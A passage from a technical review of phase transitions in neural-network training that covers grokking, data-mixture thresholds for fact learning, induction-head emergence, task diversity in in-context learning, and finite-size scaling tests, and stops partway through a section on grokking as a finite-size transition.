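More basically, the timing doesn't show whether features change, because linear models with fixed features can have the same 1/(ηλ) delay, as Pracher and colleagues point out. Their best evidence for feature growth is an experiment with 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97. During the first 3,000 steps, an extra term in the loss pushed one network in each pair towards the feature structure of a trained network. These networks took about 13,500 steps on average to reach 50 per cent accuracy on unseen questions, compared with 20,200 for their partners.

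Weight decay also isn't essential for grokking. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) reproduced it on addition modulo 97 with zero weight decay. They used cross-entropy loss, which penalises any lack of confidence in the correct answer. The loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 after training accuracy had reached 100 per cent, so training was still changing the weights.

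### Memorisation and generalisation as two phases

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2024), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate what two-layer networks learn from a modular-addition teacher and a cubic teacher. They found that after grokking, the network is in a state like the mixed phase of a first-order transition, where two phases coexist as ice and water do at 0 °C. Its representation of the teacher then differs sharply from the one it had before grokking.

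In this account, the delay comes from an entropy barrier, meaning that very few weight settings lie between the two states. Later work by Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass, so whether grokking is a phase transition remains disputed.

### A worked example with two features

Some networks have a first-order transition that one can calculate by hand. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies a three-layer linear network whose data contain two features, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8.

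Let *c* be the strength of a feature in the data and *u* its strength in the network, which is the product of three weights, one from each layer. Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. For a given *u*, this sum is smallest when the three weights are equal, so each is *u*^(1/3) and the penalty is (3λ/2)*u*^(2/3). The cost of each feature is then

½(*c* − *u*)² + (3λ/2)*u*^(2/3).

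Setting the slope to zero gives

λ = (*c* − *u*)*u*^(1/3).

The right-hand side has its maximum, (3*c*/4)(*c*/4)^(1/3), at *u* = *c*/4. If λ is above this maximum, the only solution is to ignore the feature (*u* = 0). The learned solution has the same objective value as ignoring the feature when *u* = *c*/2, which happens at λ = (*c*/2)^(4/3).

| Feature strength | Equal cost at λ | Learned solution disappears at λ | Measured jump in test error |
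|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.351 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.411 | 0.42 |

The measured thresholds are close to the points where the learned solutions disappear. If a network starts with both features and the weight decay slowly increases, it loses the weaker feature at 0.36 and the stronger one at 0.42. Ersoy and Wiesner describe the sweep in both directions, but a network that starts with neither feature should not gain them at these values. Close to *u* = 0, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so ignoring a feature remains a local minimum for every positive λ. The network's state therefore depends on its history, which is called hysteresis.

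The kind of transition depends on the number of layers. With two layers the penalty is λ*u*, and the best strength is *u* = *c* − λ, which shrinks smoothly to zero as λ rises to *c*. Adding a third layer turns this continuous transition into a jump.

Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that grokking is an escape from such a local minimum. They started some networks with only the stronger feature and set λ to 0.32. These networks took about 5,500 passes through the data to learn the weaker feature, while networks with random starting weights learned both in about ten. Training on small random batches makes the weights fluctuate, and the logarithm of the waiting time increased linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, the same law as for thermal escape over a barrier. With only 25 training examples, the test error also stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 passes and then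 dropped, as in grokking.

This explanation has problems. At λ = 0.32, according to the table, ignoring the weaker feature gives a lower loss than learning it, so the networks would have escaped to the worse solution. (One caption in the paper gives λ as 0.03, where learning the feature gives the lower loss.) Ersoy and Wiesner also put the networks into the trap deliberately, which shows that a trap can cause a long delay but not that ordinary training falls into one. Noise-driven escape also can't explain why many of Pracher and colleagues' networks generalised, because those networks trained on all their examples at every step and so had no batch noise to help them over a barrier.

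### What counts as more data

The number of training examples can be a misleading axis for a phase diagram. In Tian and colleagues' basic experiment, a random half of the questions in addition modulo 97 was enough for grokking. They then changed only the split, so that *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* were either both in the training set or both outside it. The training set still had about 4,700 questions, but none of the networks generalised in ten runs with different seeds and splits.

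The two halves differ in how many distinct facts they contain. A random half includes at least one version of about 75 per cent of the sums, while the symmetric half includes only 50 per cent. Tian and colleagues varied this coverage in two ways. Grokking appeared between 64 and 70 per cent coverage when they enlarged a random training set, and between 65 and 68 per cent when they gradually made the split less symmetric. The agreement suggests that coverage is the better control parameter for this task.

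They also drew phase maps over learning rate and weight decay for a harder task, *x*^*y* modulo 1,997. They kept the modulus fixed and enlarged the range of *x* and *y* from 97 values to 1,997. As the range grew, the memorisation region shrank and disappeared, and the comprehension region grew. Grokking did not appear at any size. With a modulus of 997, grokking appeared for ranges of 197, 397 and 597 values. When the modulus and the range grew together, it appeared mainly at intermediate sizes.

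Grokking therefore seems to need an intermediate amount of data, enough to determine the rule but not so much that the network has to learn the rule to fit the training set. On a hard task, this intermediate range may not exist. Tian and colleagues conclude that grokking is a sign that the training set is too small for the model, whereas Liu and colleagues attribute it to the training settings. Both can be right, since the settings matter only within the intermediate range.

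Tian and colleagues explain the window geometrically. They argue that adding data shrinks the set of weight settings that have a low loss on the training questions but not on the unseen ones. Much of their evidence for this shrinkage is the phase maps themselves, so the explanation is only partly independent of the maps. Training time also differs across the maps. By their formula, the number of updates falls from 150,000 for the smallest range to about 62,000 for the largest, so some of the confusion at large ranges could be due to unfinished training.

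### Settings that decide whether features are learned at all

A network can fit its data while its first layer hardly changes, so that the later layers use random features. Whether this happens depends strongly on the size of the starting weights. *Phase Diagram for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks at Infinite-Width Limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) maps training regimes by how the starting weights and the output scale change with width. Its order parameter is how far the first-layer weights move during training, relative to their starting size. As the width goes to infinity, this relative distance goes to zero in the linear regime, where the network keeps its random features. In the condensed regime, it grows without limit, and the weights of many hidden units gather around a few directions. A critical regime separates the two.

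The learning rate matters from the first steps. If it is above 2 divided by the curvature of the loss, gradient descent overshoots by more at each step. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase Diagram of Early Training Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measured learning rates relative to the highest curvature at the start of training. They found several critical values at which the early course of the loss and the curvature changes. Deeper or narrower networks also have a phase in which the curvature falls early in training. The resulting phase diagram shows where on the loss surface a network begins to learn, but not which features it acquires.

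A map from June 2026 does connect these settings to features. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, begin with a linear student and a teacher whose weight matrix W\* contains a single direction. One step with learning rate η changes the student's weights from W to

(1 − η)W + ηW\*.

The step shrinks the random starting weights and adds some of the teacher's direction. In large networks, this direction stands out from the noise only if

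η/(1 − η) > σ*r*^(1/4),

where σ is the scale of the starting weights and *r* is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. For *r* = 1/2 and σ = 1, the learning rate has to be above 0.46. With starting weights a tenth of that size, 0.08 is enough. Smaller steps work too, but take longer. At σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the direction emerges at the sixth step, so this boundary also moves as training goes on.

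### Evidence outside small arithmetic tasks

Park and colleagues tested their account by training networks with one hidden layer to predict a person's age from a photograph of their face. They varied the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights, then examined the strongest directions in the first layer. Where the test error was low, these directions showed facial features and were similar across different random starts. Where the learning rate was too low for the starting weights, they looked like noise. Where the learning rate was too high but training did not diverge, the first layer learned the principal components of the photographs, which are the patterns in which faces vary most, whether or not those patterns relate to age.

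Park and colleagues attribute this last result to overly large steps, which make the error signal fluctuate so much that it carries almost no information about age. Each update is still a multiple of an input image, so over many updates the weights take on the main patterns of variation in the images. This experiment is stronger evidence about representations than a map of accuracy alone because it used real data and examined the features directly. But the networks were small, and for nonlinear networks the theory covers mainly the first layer and the first update.

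Liu and colleagues found all four of their phases, including grokking, on the MNIST digits, but grokking does not normally occur there. According to Tian and colleagues, researchers produce grokking on MNIST by training on only 1,000 images and multiplying the starting weights by nine.

The evidence that weight decay makes networks abandon a shortcut in natural images is weaker. Truong and Truong used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and added a coloured border that usually matched the class. They expected weight decay to make networks switch from using the borders to using the objects after a delay inversely proportional to its strength, λ, but the delays did not follow this law. Accuracy on images without borders fell as weight decay increased, from 58 to 69 per cent with weak decay to 55 to 58 per cent with intermediate and 26 to 44 per cent with strong. Their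 paper is also inconsistent about whether the shortcut has larger or smaller weights than the alternative.

The composition of the data had a much clearer effect. With weight decay fixed, accuracy on images without borders was 78 per cent when half of the training images had the matching border. It fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing, when all of them did.

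## How does the make-up of the training data decide what a language model learns?

Developers of language models choose the mixture of text they train on. Most of it comes from the web, and a small part from sources dense in knowledge, such as encyclopedias, mathematics and code. In the training data for OLMo 2, a family of open language models, more than 95 per cent of the tokens come from the web and less than 0.1 per cent from Wikipedia. The mixture affects which facts a model stores, whether it forms induction heads, and whether it can solve new tasks from examples in the prompt.

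### Facts that a model never learns

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how many facts a model learns when those facts make up a limited share of its training data. They invented hundreds of thousands of people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each person's biography has five sentences, and their order and wording change every time the model sees the biography. They mixed these biographies with web text and trained Pythia-style models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). They counted a fact as memorised if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.44 per cent.

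The two control parameters are the mixing ratio *r*, here the biographies' share of the training tokens, and the size of the model, *M*. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mix, reached these accuracies (averages over three random seeds):

| Mixing ratio (*r*) | Accuracy on the biographies |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
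| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had an accuracy near zero up to *r* = 0.3 and about 80 per cent at *r* = 0.4. At a fixed *r*, accuracy also stays near zero until the model reaches a certain size, then climbs above 60 per cent. This threshold size is larger when *r* is smaller. The validation loss on the biographies, a smooth measure, shows the same transitions. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold in *r*, but they trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, with far fewer biographies.

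More training barely helps below the threshold. At *r* = 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer, on 512 billion tokens. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, yet the model's accuracy stayed near zero. Above *r* = 0.4, the training time needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/*r*, as expected if only the number of repetitions mattered. At lower ratios, it grows much faster than 1/*r* as *r* falls. At *r* = 0.25, reaching 40 per cent accuracy took more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios.

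The biographies would easily fit into the model. Earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that language models can store about two bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for this model. A biography contains roughly 45 bits of information, so all 320,000 need about 14 million bits, a tenth of the model's capacity.

### Limited capacity and marginal value

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for capacity. Their theory treats a fully trained model as one that can store *M* bits and chooses the bits that lower its average loss the most, like someone filling a knapsack with the most valuable items. (They take *M* to be proportional to the number of parameters.)

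Suppose that each fact appears with frequency *f* in the whole training mixture. Storing one bit about such a fact lowers the average loss by *f*, and the last bit is worth as much as the first. Web text has diminishing returns, because a model stores its most useful patterns first. Its loss roughly follows

L = C + A/*M*^α,

where C and A are constants. In this section, α stands for the exponent of the web-text loss, not for sample complexity. Taking the derivative shows that one more bit of capacity lowers this loss by αA/*M*^(α+1). Web text makes up a share 1 − *r* of the mixture, so a model that has spent all its capacity on web text gains by moving a bit to the facts only if

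*f* > (1 − *r*)αA/*M*^(α+1).

When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1, and the threshold frequency is proportional to *M*^−(α+1). Below this threshold, the best model stores nothing about the facts. Longer training repeats the facts more times but leaves *f* unchanged, so storing them remains a poor use of capacity.

To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of very different frequency and mixed them into web text at *r* = 0.01. For each model size *M*, they checked the groups from most to least common and took the frequency of the first group with accuracy below 80 per cent as the threshold. The threshold fell as *M*^−1.152. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the theory predicts *M*^−1.283. For a model ten times larger, the predicted threshold is 19 times lower and the measured one is 14 times lower. The experiment supports a threshold that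 falls somewhat faster than 1/*M*, but the exact exponent is less certain.

They also looked for the law in existing models, using 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. Nobody had counted how often these facts occur in the models' training data, so they used page views of the matching Wikipedia articles as a proxy. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the minimum popularity at which a model reliably recalls a fact falls roughly as a power of model size, with a different exponent in each family. This agrees with the theory's general form, though page views are only a rough substitute for frequency in the training data.

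### How abrupt the threshold is

The knapsack argument predicts that accuracy on the facts starts to rise at the threshold but does not jump. Just past the threshold, the model moves a few bits of capacity from web text to facts. This raises the value of the next bit of web text, so the model moves no more until *f* or *M* increases further. The rise should still be steep when the facts need little capacity. If they fill a tenth of the model's capacity, as in the 70-million-parameter model, a rise that starts at *r* = 0.25 should be complete by about *r* = 0.28, but the measured accuracy is only 58 per cent at *r* = 0.45. Unfinished training explains part of the difference, since the same model reached 40 per cent accuracy at *r* = 0.3 when it trained for longer.

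A developer can get a model to learn more facts by removing some from the training data, so that the rest appear more often. When Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model with all 1.28 million biographies at *r* = 0.2, its accuracy was 0.4 per cent. When they kept only 720,000 biographies at the same *r*, the model learned 40 per cent of the original set. With 800,000, it learned 1.2 per cent. Each biography appeared only a tenth less often with 800,000 than with 720,000, yet the model lost nearly all the learning, although most of these settings were run only once.

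Stating facts in fewer words raises the frequency of each fact without discarding any. Gu and colleagues added compact entries to a set of real Wikipedia biographies, each containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and kept *r* at 0.1. When these entries amounted to 30 per cent of the tokens in the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

The threshold also applies to simple calculations. In one test, models had to compute the slope of a line through two points with whole-number coordinates. The test had 99 million possible problems, and a typical run at *r* = 0.4 included fewer than 3.5 million of them. A model above the threshold still answered 60 per cent of randomly chosen problems correctly, so it had learned a procedure. On real mixtures, the change may be harder to see, because a source such as Wikipedia contains facts that vary in frequency and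 difficulty, each with its own threshold.

### Shortcuts below the threshold

A model may learn a shortcut when its data contain too few examples of a task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models with 163 million parameters which of two countries is larger. Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but the source text mentions France about three times as often. A model can choose the country it has seen more often, the country in a fixed position in the question (first or last), or the correct country. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the answers and measured how much worse it predicted them when each strategy was left out.

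The models trained on 1.1 billion tokens, of which worked comparisons made up 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent. With 0 or 0.01 per cent, the models first relied on how often the text mentioned each country, then on position, and never learned the comparison. With 0.1 per cent, they used both shortcuts before they began to use the correct values after about 2,500 steps. With 1 per cent, they skipped the position shortcut and began to answer correctly within the first 1,000 steps. The frequency shortcut was equally strong in all four cases. Its strength depends on how unevenly the text mentions the countries, and it almost disappears when every country appears equally often.

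The four shares are far apart, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. The runs were also short, and longer training might have moved the threshold. The evidence for the order of the strategies is stronger. Chan, Huang and colleagues found the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text without added comparisons, although some phases were missing for some tasks and model sizes.

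### How much repetition induction heads need

Induction heads copy from earlier text, so they are useful only if texts repeat themselves. Lavie and colleagues' theory of the copy head gives a threshold in the amount of data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) instead measures how much repetition the data must contain.

The researchers distinguish two properties of repetition. Suppose a text contains "New York" and later "New" again. The frequency, P_A, is the proportion of tokens that are repeats like the second "New". The reliability, P_B, is the chance that the same token ("York") follows again. They generated artificial text from the token-pair statistics of web pages, setting both properties to chosen values. They then trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. Each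 model had two layers and 50 million parameters.

Their order parameter is a prefix-matching score. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measure how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token that came right after its first occurrence. A perfect induction head would score 1. Aoyama and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the highest score in each model. The curve passes through one half at

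P_B = 0.156 · P_A^−0.378.

| Frequency (P_A) | Reliability needed (P_B) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency. If reliability is halved, frequency must increase more than sixfold to stay on the boundary. Heads form at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although the text contains the same number of repeated pairs in both cases. In the second case, a head that copied "York" whenever "New" appeared a second time would be wrong nine times out of ten.

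The boundary is approximate. At a frequency of 0.1, heads already formed at a reliability of 0.3, a little below the fitted value. Other properties of the text also matter near the boundary. In an experiment with fully artificial languages at these same values, heads formed only if a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and if tokens also fell into categories whose members behaved similarly. When each token was independent of the one before it, no amount of repetition produced a high prefix-matching score, though other measures showed some copying.

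### When induction heads form

In ordinary text, repetition is common enough for heads to form, except with very short contexts (16 tokens or fewer in these experiments). Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing depends mainly on two training settings. The batch size, B, is the number of sequences the model processes in one training step, and the context size, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence. Heads begin to form after about

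N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38 tokens, with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000.

The Pythia models used B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. B^0.63 is then about 79 and C^0.38 is about 18, so N ≈ 574,000 × 79 × 18, or roughly 0.8 billion tokens. Each step processes 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 million tokens, so the heads should begin to form after about 390 steps. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the law gives only 46 million tokens, but 2,800 steps. With larger batches, the heads therefore form after fewer steps but more tokens, because doubling the data in a step doesn't double the progress made in that step.

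The researchers fitted the law to 35 models, and its predictions correlate with the measured values at 0.986. In tests on models left out of the fit, the law usually explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation. The researchers also report no significant effect of model size between 50 million and 7 billion parameters (p = 0.97).

This independence of size is less certain than the p-value suggests. Every model above 350 million parameters belongs to the Pythia family and used the same batch and context size, so the larger models test the law at only one setting. The 95 per cent confidence interval is also consistent with a moderate effect: a model 100 times larger could need between 0.55 and 1.8 times as many tokens to form its heads. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that larger models learn to continue repeated sequences sooner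 on the same data. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because one concerns attention and the other prediction, and a head can attend to the right token before the model predicts that token correctly.

The change looks sudden, but it depends smoothly on tokens. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contribute most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run rather than concentrated around the jump. Masking 95 per cent of the examples in the interval where induction heads form did not stop the heads from developing. A steady accumulation of ordinary text is therefore enough to set off the jump, without any special batch of data.

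### Remembering an answer or reading it from the prompt

A model can also use the context to work out a task it has never seen. Whether it learns to do this depends on how well it could perform from memory alone. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by a ninth that the model had to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels.

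In some sequences, called bursty, the character in the ninth image also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy its label from the context. The researchers then tested whether a trained model used the context or its memory. One test used new characters with arbitrary labels, so only the context could help. The other used familiar characters that did not appear in the context, so only memory could help.

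With more bursty sequences, the models got better at reading labels from the context and worse at remembering them. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. So did giving characters several possible labels or making their images more varied, because both make memorising harder. Most models were good at only one of the two methods, but some learned both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies falling roughly as one over the rank. These models memorised the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural language fall at about this rate, which may help explain why language models can do both. The effects were gradual, so the experiments identified control parameters but no sharp boundary.

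### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a threshold in the number of training tasks. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with an input x and the value w·x plus some noise, and the model has to predict the value for the next input. During training, w always comes from a fixed set of tasks, and the size of this set is the control parameter.

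Two ideal methods serve as reference points. The ideal memoriser has a list of every training task. It gives task *i* a weight proportional to exp(−E_i/2σ²), where E_i is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, and averages the tasks with these weights. This is the best method on the training tasks. Ridge regression finds the w that fits the examples best, with a penalty on large values, without using a list of tasks. It is the best method for new tasks.

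With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error on both old and new tasks was close to that of the memoriser. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To test whether this change could become sharper, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences while keeping the number of tasks fixed. The extra training moved the model away from ridge regression when there were up to about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but closer to it from 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks. The change therefore becomes steeper with more data, and the researchers expect it to become sharp in the limit of infinitely many sequences per task.

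At the threshold, the model has seen each task several thousand times, and the memoriser would still have a lower training loss than ridge regression. The transformer generalises because it doesn't reach the lowest possible training loss. Training a smaller transformer four times longer did not move its threshold, so the result isn't just due to unfinished training, though no finite run can rule this out completely.

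The threshold falls with stronger weight decay. It roughly doubles each time the number of dimensions doubles, from 2¹⁴ at 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ at 32. In small transformers, adding width or depth raises the threshold, but widening the main model had no visible effect.

### A version one can solve

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated a similar transition in a simpler network. The network has a single attention layer without the softmax and solves the same kind of regression task in *d* dimensions. The number of tasks, *k*, and the number of examples per prompt grow in proportion to *d*, while the number of training prompts grows as *d*². The control parameter is κ = *k*/*d*, and the order parameter is the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks.

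With very long prompts, very many training prompts and no noise, the gap is

1 − κ for κ < 1, and 0 for κ > 1.

If there are fewer tasks than dimensions, the training tasks leave some directions uncovered. On average, a share 1 − κ of a new task lies in those directions, where the network has learned nothing. Once there are at least as many tasks as dimensions, they cover every direction. The gap closes continuously, with a kink at κ = 1. Noise makes the gap larger below κ = 1 but leaves the kink in place. With prompts of realistic length, the kink becomes a smooth bend, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/κ.

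Some steps in the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations of the network agree with the formulas. Lu and colleagues also found a transition from memorising to generalising in full transformers. The linear network's threshold is at κ = 1, but in Raventós and colleagues' transformer experiments it was at 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions, or κ = 2,048. A likely reason is that the linear network can adapt only to the directions its tasks cover, whereas a transformer can memorise the tasks individually, so it needs many more of them before memorising stops being the better strategy. The formulas explain why the threshold should grow in proportion to the dimension, but not how high it is in a transformer.

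Two theoretical studies find further effects of task diversity. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) applies the replica method to nonlinear tasks and finds that training on more tasks narrows the gap between error on the training tasks and error on new ones. This holds both for networks that learn features and for those with fixed features, but in fixed-feature networks it also raises the error on the training tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that diversity can also speed up training, because the network first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences faster.

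### Four competing algorithms

The regression experiments compare two methods, but a model may be able to learn more than two. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, each defined by a table of probabilities for the next state given the current one. Each chain had ten states, and the number of chains in the training set ranged from 4 to 2,048.

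A model can predict the next state by retrieval, finding the training chains that best match the sequence, or by inference, estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself. Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states, which makes four algorithms. To tell them apart, the researchers shuffled the sequences, which destroys the information in pairs, and checked whether predictions for new chains were biased towards the training chains. This gave a phase diagram with four regions, plotted by the number of chains and the number of training steps. A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduces the model's predictions almost perfectly.

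With few chains, the model ends up retrieving, while with many it infers from pairs, which also works for new chains. At intermediate numbers, about 64 to 128 chains, it learns to infer from pairs after several hundred steps and then slowly goes back to retrieval. Its error on new chains falls and later rises, while the training loss keeps falling. Retrieval from pairs has the lower training loss but takes longer to learn, which explains why in-context learning can be transient, as Chan, Santoro and colleagues had also seen in some of their runs.

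*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced which parts of the network carry out each algorithm and found two thresholds in the number of chains. Inference from pairs relies on an induction head. Retrieval from pairs uses attention to summarise the whole sequence, and later layers turn this summary into the probabilities of the matching chain. Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit forms first, and the network never goes through a stage of general inference from pairs. Above it, the induction head forms first, after the same number of steps however many chains there are.

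The upper threshold depends on the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network learns the general solution but later replaces it with memorisation. The time the general solution lasts is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving the distance makes it last about four times as long. Above the upper threshold, the network can't reliably store the individual chains, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that it keeps the general solution indefinitely.

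It is still unknown whether diverse training data can preserve a general solution indefinitely. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a theory for artificial documents, each written from one of D topics with a vocabulary of K words. In this theory, a network trained on enough topics learns the general, in-context solution first. More topics make that solution last longer, but with enough data the specialised solution replaces it. For transformers trained on N documents of T words, the losses fall on a single curve when plotted against NT/(DK), the number of training words per entry in the table of topics and words. A network too small to store the whole table might still keep the general solution, which would agree with Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold.

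### Why larger models can be better at facts and worse at generalising

In all these cases, the composition of the data determines whether one way of lowering the loss beats its rivals. The effects of model size and training time nevertheless differ:

| What the model learns | Control parameter in the data | Effect of a larger model | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Frequency of each fact | Learns rarer facts | Little effect below the threshold |
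| Induction heads | Frequency and reliability of repetition | No clear effect on timing | Heads form after a roughly predictable number of tokens |
| Solving new tasks | Number of different tasks | Often needs more tasks | Can replace the general solution with memorisation |

The opposite effects of model size on facts and on new tasks may have the same cause. If a training set contains *k* equally common tasks, each makes up 1/*k* of the data, so adding tasks makes each one rarer. A larger model can memorise rarer items, so it learns more facts, but it also keeps memorising tasks at a diversity where a smaller model would have to generalise. Park, Lubana and colleagues found that a transformer four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference from pairs appeared. Making a network four times as wide gives it about 16 times as many weights, so the frequency of the rarest chain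 it memorised fell roughly in inverse proportion to its size, which is close to the law for facts. But this compares only two widths, and the researchers attribute the shift to larger models learning retrieval faster, in which case the cause would be speed, not capacity.

Explanations based on learning speed and on capacity also lead to different predictions about training time. In Gu and colleagues' theory, the best model with limited capacity ignores rare facts, so longer training doesn't help. If a general solution appears first only because it is learned faster, memorisation can still replace it later. Induction heads have less need to compete for capacity, since one mechanism can copy any token without storing each pair separately. This would fit with the lack of a clear effect of model size on when they form. With a data mixture that works well for a small model, a large model may therefore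 learn facts that the small one ignored, but it may also memorise tasks that the small one had to solve from the prompt.

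## Are these changes true phase transitions?

The thresholds in language models are steep, but a steep curve can still be smooth, and a grid of ten settings rarely shows whether it is. To call a boundary a phase transition, a researcher needs an order parameter that distinguishes its two sides, a series of systems in which the change gets sharper as size increases, and evidence that the sharpening doesn't eventually stop, as it would in a crossover.

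*From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the order parameter should preferably not be the metric whose jump needs explaining. If only test accuracy jumps, the jump may be an artifact of the test. System size is harder to deal with. A physicist can simulate a larger magnet made of the same atoms at the same temperature, but a grokking experiment has no obvious equivalent, because making the network wider or deeper changes the kind of system as well as its size.

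### Finite-size scaling and the Binder cumulant

Finite-size scaling is the study of how the smoothing of a transition depends on size. Let x be the setting, x_c the position of a continuous transition and L the size of the system. Near x_c, the range over which the change takes place shrinks as L^(−1/ν), where the exponent ν depends on the kind of transition. Measurements then depend on x and L mainly through the combination

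(x − x_c)L^(1/ν).

If the theory holds, plotting suitably rescaled measurements against this combination makes the curves for all sizes coincide. Physicists call this data collapse.

A simpler test uses the Binder cumulant, which the physicist Kurt Binder introduced in 1981. For an order parameter *m* measured in many samples, it is

U = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩/(3⟨*m*²⟩²),

where the angle brackets stand for averages over the samples. In a disordered magnet, *m* has a normal distribution around zero, so ⟨*m*⁴⟩ = 3⟨*m*²⟩² and U = 0. In an ordered magnet, *m* is close to either +*m*₀ or −*m*₀, so ⟨*m*⁴⟩ = ⟨*m*²⟩² and U = 2/3. The unit of *m* cancels out. Near a continuous transition, U therefore depends only on the combination above, which is zero at x_c for every L, so the curves for all sizes cross there.

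Take a made-up magnet with U = 1/3 + (1/3) tanh(L(x − 0.4)):

| Setting (x) | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Larger systems have a lower U below 0.40 and a higher U above it, and the curve approaches a step as L increases. If the factor L in the formula stopped growing at 20, all larger systems would follow the L = 20 column, and the change would be a crossover.

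Curves for different system sizes cross at exactly one point only when the systems are very large, as *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) notes, so some scatter in the crossings is normal. A steady drift as the systems grow is evidence against a true transition. *Two temperature scales in the Ising model on the {5,4} hyperbolic lattice* (2026) describes a model magnet in which the crossings, and the stretch needed to make the Binder curves match, were still drifting at the largest size. This points to a crossover, even though the stretched curves matched almost perfectly.

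Near a first-order transition, some samples are in one phase and some in the other, so the distribution of *m* has separate peaks. If a tenth of the samples have *m* = ±1 and the rest have *m* close to 0, then ⟨*m*²⟩ and ⟨*m*⁴⟩ are both about 0.1, and U ≈ 1 − 0.1/0.03, or about −2.3. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) gives a deep negative minimum in U, together with a two-peaked distribution, as the usual sign of a first-order transition.

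### The test applied to grokking

Bi, Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (March 2026). They used the modulus *p*, restricted to primes, as the measure of size. Raising *p* makes the task larger while the two-layer transformer and its training settings stay the same. The control parameter is the training fraction, the share of the *p*² questions that the network trains on.

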